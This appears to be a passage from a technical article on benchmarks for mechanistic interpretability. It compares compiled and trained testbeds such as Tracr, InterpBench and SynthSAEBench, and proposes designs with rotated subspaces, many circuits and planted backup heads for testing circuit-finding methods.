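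| Tracr models | A compiler, from a written program | Yes | Only after compression | None | 1 | Circuit search, probes | Whether SAEs find features, whether a method finds backups |
| Trained toy networks | Training; researchers inferred it | No | Yes | None planted | 5 to 102 functions | Parameter decomposition | Search over heads and layers |
| Rotation network | Its designers, by hand | No | Yes | Six averaged copies of each circuit neuron | 557 circuits | Methods that find groups of neurons | Search over heads and layers |
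| InterpBench | A program chose the places, training the weights | Not required | Little | Penalised | 1 | Circuit search | SAEs, claims about directions inside a component |
| SynthSAEBench | A random generator | No | Yes | Not applicable | None | SAEs, probes | Anything that measures effects on an output |
| Planted behaviours | Researchers chose the behaviour, training the mechanism | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Those of a whole language model | Tools that describe behaviour | Claims about where a behaviour sits |

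The redundancy column is nearly empty. None of these systems is known to have a component that takes over when another fails, whereas GPT-2 has backup heads that largely do. The compiled and InterpBench transformers also perform only one task each, while a language model performs many.

### When failing an easy test counts

Three of these testbeds share much the same defence, that a method which fails on an easy system will also fail on a hard one. Lindner and colleagues call success on a Tracr model a minimum bar, Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a worst-case analysis, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test.

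If a method fails on a testbed, nobody should trust it on real networks, provided the testbed has everything the method relies on and adds no difficulty that real networks lack. A compiled model meets both conditions for ACDC. ACDC relies on important connections having a visible effect when it cuts them. In a compiled model they do, and idle connections have no effect. So if ACDC failed on a compiled model, and the answer key was correct, nobody should trust it on GPT-2.

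SAEs don't meet the first condition, because they rely on features being rarely active. Suppose a layer has two features at right angles, each with strength 1 when active, and an SAE has a spare latent that could represent both features at once. If each feature is independently active on 90 per cent of inputs, both are active on 81 per cent and exactly one on 18 per cent. With only the two correct latents, the SAE would average 1.8 active latents per input, and using the combined latent as well would reduce this to 0.99. The sparsity penalty therefore strongly favours learning the combined latent, which would be wrong according to the answer key. If each feature is active on only 1 per cent of inputs, the combined latent reduces the average from 0.02 to 0.0199, so there is almost no reason to learn it.

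Compiled programs tend to have variables that are active most of the time. In frac_prevs, for example, the answer is above zero at every position from the first "x" onwards. An SAE could fail on such a model and still work on a language model with many sparse features. Gupta and colleagues think models with known circuits should in principle be a good test for SAEs, because an SAE ought to recover the values of the circuit's variables, though InterpBench's own models are too simple for this.

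Parameter decomposition has a similar problem. It separates mechanisms partly by finding which ones the model needs for each input, but a model that runs one short program needs nearly all of them for every input.

The second condition can also fail, and may have for EAP because InterpBench's gradients are small. Settings may also cause unfair failures. Gupta and colleagues argue that Tracr's networks are too unrealistic for tuning circuit-finding methods, so a threshold that suits GPT-2 may be a poor choice for a compiled model, and vice versa.

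The minimum bar is therefore fairer to some methods than to others. A search over components needs little more than a network whose parts have visible effects, which compiled models provide. Methods designed for distributed computation often need sparsity or variety, which those models lack. If evaluators count these methods' failures or leave the methods out, localist methods will look better than they should.

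Controls can help identify unfair failures. Chanin scored ordinary SAEs alongside four of known quality: a perfect SAE, two with random weights and one with a shuffled decoder. If a score can't put these four in the right order, it can't be trusted to rank the others. For a method that fails on a single-task model, the natural control is a second model that adds what the first lacks, for example one that performs many tasks. If the method succeeds on the second model, its failure on the first is weak evidence about language models. No control covers everything, because real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to model, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge.

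### Realistic training or a known algorithm

In a 2025 online exchange, Zach Furman argued that most of machine learning has public benchmarks that quickly eliminate bad ideas, while interpretability has none, so its researchers must design their own safeguards against fooling themselves. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked on both InterpBench and SynthSAEBench, asked why the field shouldn't require methods to reveal the mechanism in models where researchers already know it. Researchers would then only have to build a realistic enough model, rather than rule out every source of doubt. InterpBench was based on that idea, and Garriga-Alonso still found it plausible that a better version could drive progress.

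Furman agreed that this was a good direction but saw a dilemma. If researchers train a model realistically, they don't know whether it learned the algorithm they expected, but if they force it to learn a particular algorithm, the algorithm and the training may not be realistic. Furman thought the problem might be solvable, but that for now nobody should simply try to raise a score on InterpBench, as developers do with exam-style benchmarks for language models.

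The first problem has already occurred in Braun and colleagues' compressed-computation network, where Bhagat and colleagues found leaks, and the second has occurred in InterpBench, whose gradients are small.

The dilemma may even understate the problem, because forcing an algorithm on a network doesn't guarantee the network will follow it exactly. Lindner and colleagues' compressed sorting program deviated from its algorithm, as did many of InterpBench's main models.

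One way to avoid choosing is to train a network normally and work out its program afterwards. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite a trained transformer as an equivalent program in RASP, the language that Tracr compiles. They then use causal interventions to find a small part of it that is sufficient for the task. On small transformers trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks, the method often recovered simple programs when the network also worked on inputs longer than those it was trained on.

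Such networks would make attractive testbeds because nobody chose where their computations are located. But the ground truth would come from an interpretability method that is itself biased towards localist explanations. A search for a small sufficient program would tend to drop one of two redundant copies, so a method that correctly found both would be penalised. Ground truth would also be available mainly for networks that learned something simple.

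Lindner and colleagues suggest two compromises. One is to train each layer separately and assemble them by hand, which gives learned weights but fixes what passes between the layers. The other is to replace part of a trained model with a compiled version of what researchers think it does. They report that other researchers did something similar with a transformer that had learned modular addition, and that replacing some of its components with an idealised version could improve its performance. Such a result is strong evidence for an explanation of an ordinary trained network, but someone has to find the explanation first.

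### Hiding variables from axes and heads

The simplest change to a testbed is to rotate the residual stream of a compiled model. Tracr's transformers leave out layer normalization, which usually rescales each coordinate separately, so the weights can absorb the rotation without changing any output. The drop in a method's score after the rotation measures how much the method depends on the axes.

To challenge searches over whole heads as well, researchers could build on Gupta and colleagues' proposal to train at the level of subspaces, and plant each variable in a subspace that cuts across heads. Suppose a layer has four heads that each output 16 numbers. We could join these into one vector *h* of 64 numbers, choose four random directions in it, and let *P* be the projection onto those directions. Interchange training would then use the swap

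new *h* = *h*(base) + *P*(*h*(source) − *h*(base))

and penalise the network unless this changed the answer as the program requires. Training would also have to swap the other 60 dimensions and penalise any change in the answer, or the network could keep a second copy of the variable there.

If a method proposes its own four-dimensional subspace with projection *Q*, one can score it by

overlap = trace(*PQ*) / 4

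This is 1 if the two subspaces are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Random guesses would average 4/64, or about 0.06. A search over heads could show only that all four heads matter, which doesn't locate the variable.

This design has its own bias. The training keeps the directions fixed and adjusts the network until it passes the swap test, which is the same test that distributed alignment search (DAS) uses to find directions in a fixed network. A good score for DAS would therefore be less impressive than a good score for a method that makes no swaps.

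### Many circuits, and an adjustable amount of spread

A model with many circuits would give SAEs and parameter decomposition the sparsity they need. If a model had 50 circuits and each input used one of them, a variable belonging to one circuit would be active on at most 2 per cent of inputs.

It would also make circuit search harder. A method that returns every working head is right in a single-task model, but its precision on any one task is 0.1 in a model with ten separate circuits of three heads each. Anders and Garriga-Alonso's models already combine a few circuits, but combining more may be hard, since this kind of training often fails even for a single program.

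Another approach is to increase the difficulty in steps. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) tests a decomposition method called L3D on four toy networks. Only the features overlap in the first network, while the circuits overlap too in the second. The third uses circuits of higher rank, which can't be reduced to reading one direction and writing another, and the fourth adds a more complicated loss landscape. But the task also changes, from copying the inputs to multiplying them by a matrix and then to squaring them, so a method's failure on the fourth network could be due to the new task.

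It would be better to keep the program fixed and change only how widely the network spreads it. For example, one could split a compiled attention head into *n* heads, rather than the two suggested earlier, with each writing 1/*n* of the original head's output. The answer key would remain exact for every *n*. Removing one head would lower the output by 1/*n*, so a method that keeps only heads with an effect above 0.2 would find all of them when *n* is 4 or less and none when *n* is 5 or more.

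A ranking-based score such as AUROC wouldn't fall in this model, because the idle heads have no effect and even an effect of 1/100 ranks above zero. The idle heads therefore need small effects of their own. If these ranged up to 0.1, the score would begin to fall once *n* passed 10.

SynthSAEBench already has settings of this kind for overlap, correlation and hierarchy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that changing one setting can raise one score while lowering another. Stronger correlations between features made SAEs reconstruct activations better but detect features slightly worse, as expected if an SAE merges features that often occur together.

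An adjustable testbed would also avoid the need for different scores, which complicates comparisons between planted circuits and language models. Every version of the model would have the same program and the same kind of answer key, so one could plot each method's AUROC against *n*. If existing testbeds favour localist methods, the AUROC of those methods should start high and fall faster than that of the others.

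### A worked design with planted backups

Chen and colleagues built a very small network with a planted backup, modelled on Conmy and colleagues' hand-built one. Two attention heads each output 1, and an MLP computes

1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)

where *x* is the sum of the heads' outputs, so one working head is enough. The methods behaved as Chen and colleagues' analysis of OR gates predicts. Which head ACDC and Edge Pruning kept depended on ACDC's search order or Edge Pruning's starting values.

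This can be extended to any number of backups. Suppose a layer has six heads and the program has to pass on a bit *v*. One main head and its backups each write *v*, the other heads write nothing, and the MLP combines the results as above. Four methods try to rank the working heads above the idle ones:

- Single removal scores a head by how much the output changes when that head alone is missing.
- Sequential removal drops a head for good if the output doesn't change, as ACDC does with connections.
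- Pair removal scores a head by the largest change it causes when removed either alone or after one other head.
- Shapley values average a head's contribution over every order of putting the heads back.

The table gives the AUROC each method should get when *v* = 1, and the number of combinations of missing heads it has to try.

| Planted backups | Single removal | Sequential removal | Pair removal | Shapley values |
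|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Two | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Combinations to try | 6 | 6 | 21 | 63 |

All four methods are perfect without backups, so an ordinary compiled model can't distinguish them. With one backup, single removal does no better than guessing, because removing any one head has no effect. With two backups, the same is true of pair removal, because a third copy always remains. Sequential removal finds exactly one working head each time. The Shapley value of each working head falls from 1 without backups to 1/2 with one and 1/3 with two, but stays above the idle heads' value of zero.

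The number of combinations to test rises quickly in larger networks. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so testing each head and each pair would take 10,440 combinations, and adding every group of three would bring the total to nearly 498,000. Shapley values would have to be estimated from a sample, and sampling noise could hide small values.

The builder of such a testbed must also decide what counts as a correct answer. If the task is to find heads that are enough to produce the behaviour, any one copy is correct, and sequential removal should get full marks. Finding all the heads that can produce the behaviour requires identifying every copy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes circuit search as sampling from a set of circuits that differ in structure but are functionally interchangeable. A testbed with planted backups could report two scores, one for finding any circuit in this set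 and one for finding them all.

A program with only backups would favour methods that restore parts, because in this design those methods find every copy, however many there are. The program should therefore also include an AND gate, which Chen and colleagues build with ReLU(*x* − 1), so that a method must both remove and restore parts to do well.

Small numerical details can change the result. With no backups, *x* is exactly 1, the corner of the ReLU. Standard software treats the slope there as zero, so EAP would miss the only working head. If each head wrote 0.9 instead, EAP would find it. But then, with one backup, removing either copy would lower the output from 1 to 0.9, and single removal would score a perfect AUROC because the idle heads have no effect. Giving some idle heads effects larger than 0.1 would make the test hard again.

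One could make a version with learned weights by writing the duplicate into the program as two variables that each hold *v*, followed by a step that takes the larger. InterpBench's training procedure could then assign each variable to its own head. A later layer could write the second copy only if the first is missing, which would imitate GPT-2's backup heads more closely. The second copy would then be inactive on ordinary inputs, so methods that only record activity could not find it.

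### How much redundancy to plant

A testbed with too many backups would be as unrealistic as one with none, and the evidence is mixed on how many would be realistic. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* describes a hand-annotated arithmetic circuit in which several heads carry the third number to the end of the prompt. One head is a backup for the main one, and another becomes clearly important only after both of those are suppressed. This resembles the case with two planted backups, but removing the main head alone still has some effect.

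*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found no backup for a whole circuit. The study looked for circuits that represent whether something is alive, removed the smallest one with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, and ran EAP-IG again on the remaining connections. In all four models, the best new circuit had a faithfulness near zero. The paper notes that a large, spread-out backup could still exist. Individual steps could also have backups that this test would miss. If two heads can do the first step of a circuit but only one can do the last, removing the whole circuit leaves the spare head for the first step with nothing to feed into.

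Chen and colleagues sorted the connections in GPT-2's name-completion circuit by whether removal, restoration or both could detect them. Connections that behaved like backups nearly always joined heads with the same function to a common target, usually a few layers away at most. Connections whose effects added up contributed much more to the output than backups did. The sorting is approximate because it depends on the two circuits being about the same size.

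They also ran each method with 30 random seeds. On the name task, the 1,000-connection circuits that Edge Pruning found differed from one another by about 90 more connections with removal alone than with removal and restoration together. Chen and colleagues attribute this to an arbitrary choice among backups. But they combined the two procedures by averaging their masks, and averaging itself reduces random variation, which may explain part of the difference.

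These findings suggest giving backups to single steps rather than whole circuits, placing them in nearby layers, and letting most of the computation add up across heads. The backups should probably also be imperfect. If a backup writes only a fraction *r* of the main head's value and the network takes the larger of the two, removing the main head lowers the output by a fraction 1 − *r*. Setting *r* to 0.95 would match the roughly 5 per cent drop that Wang, Variengien and colleagues saw when they removed GPT-2's three name movers. Testing lower values would show how strong a backup has to be before each method starts to fail.
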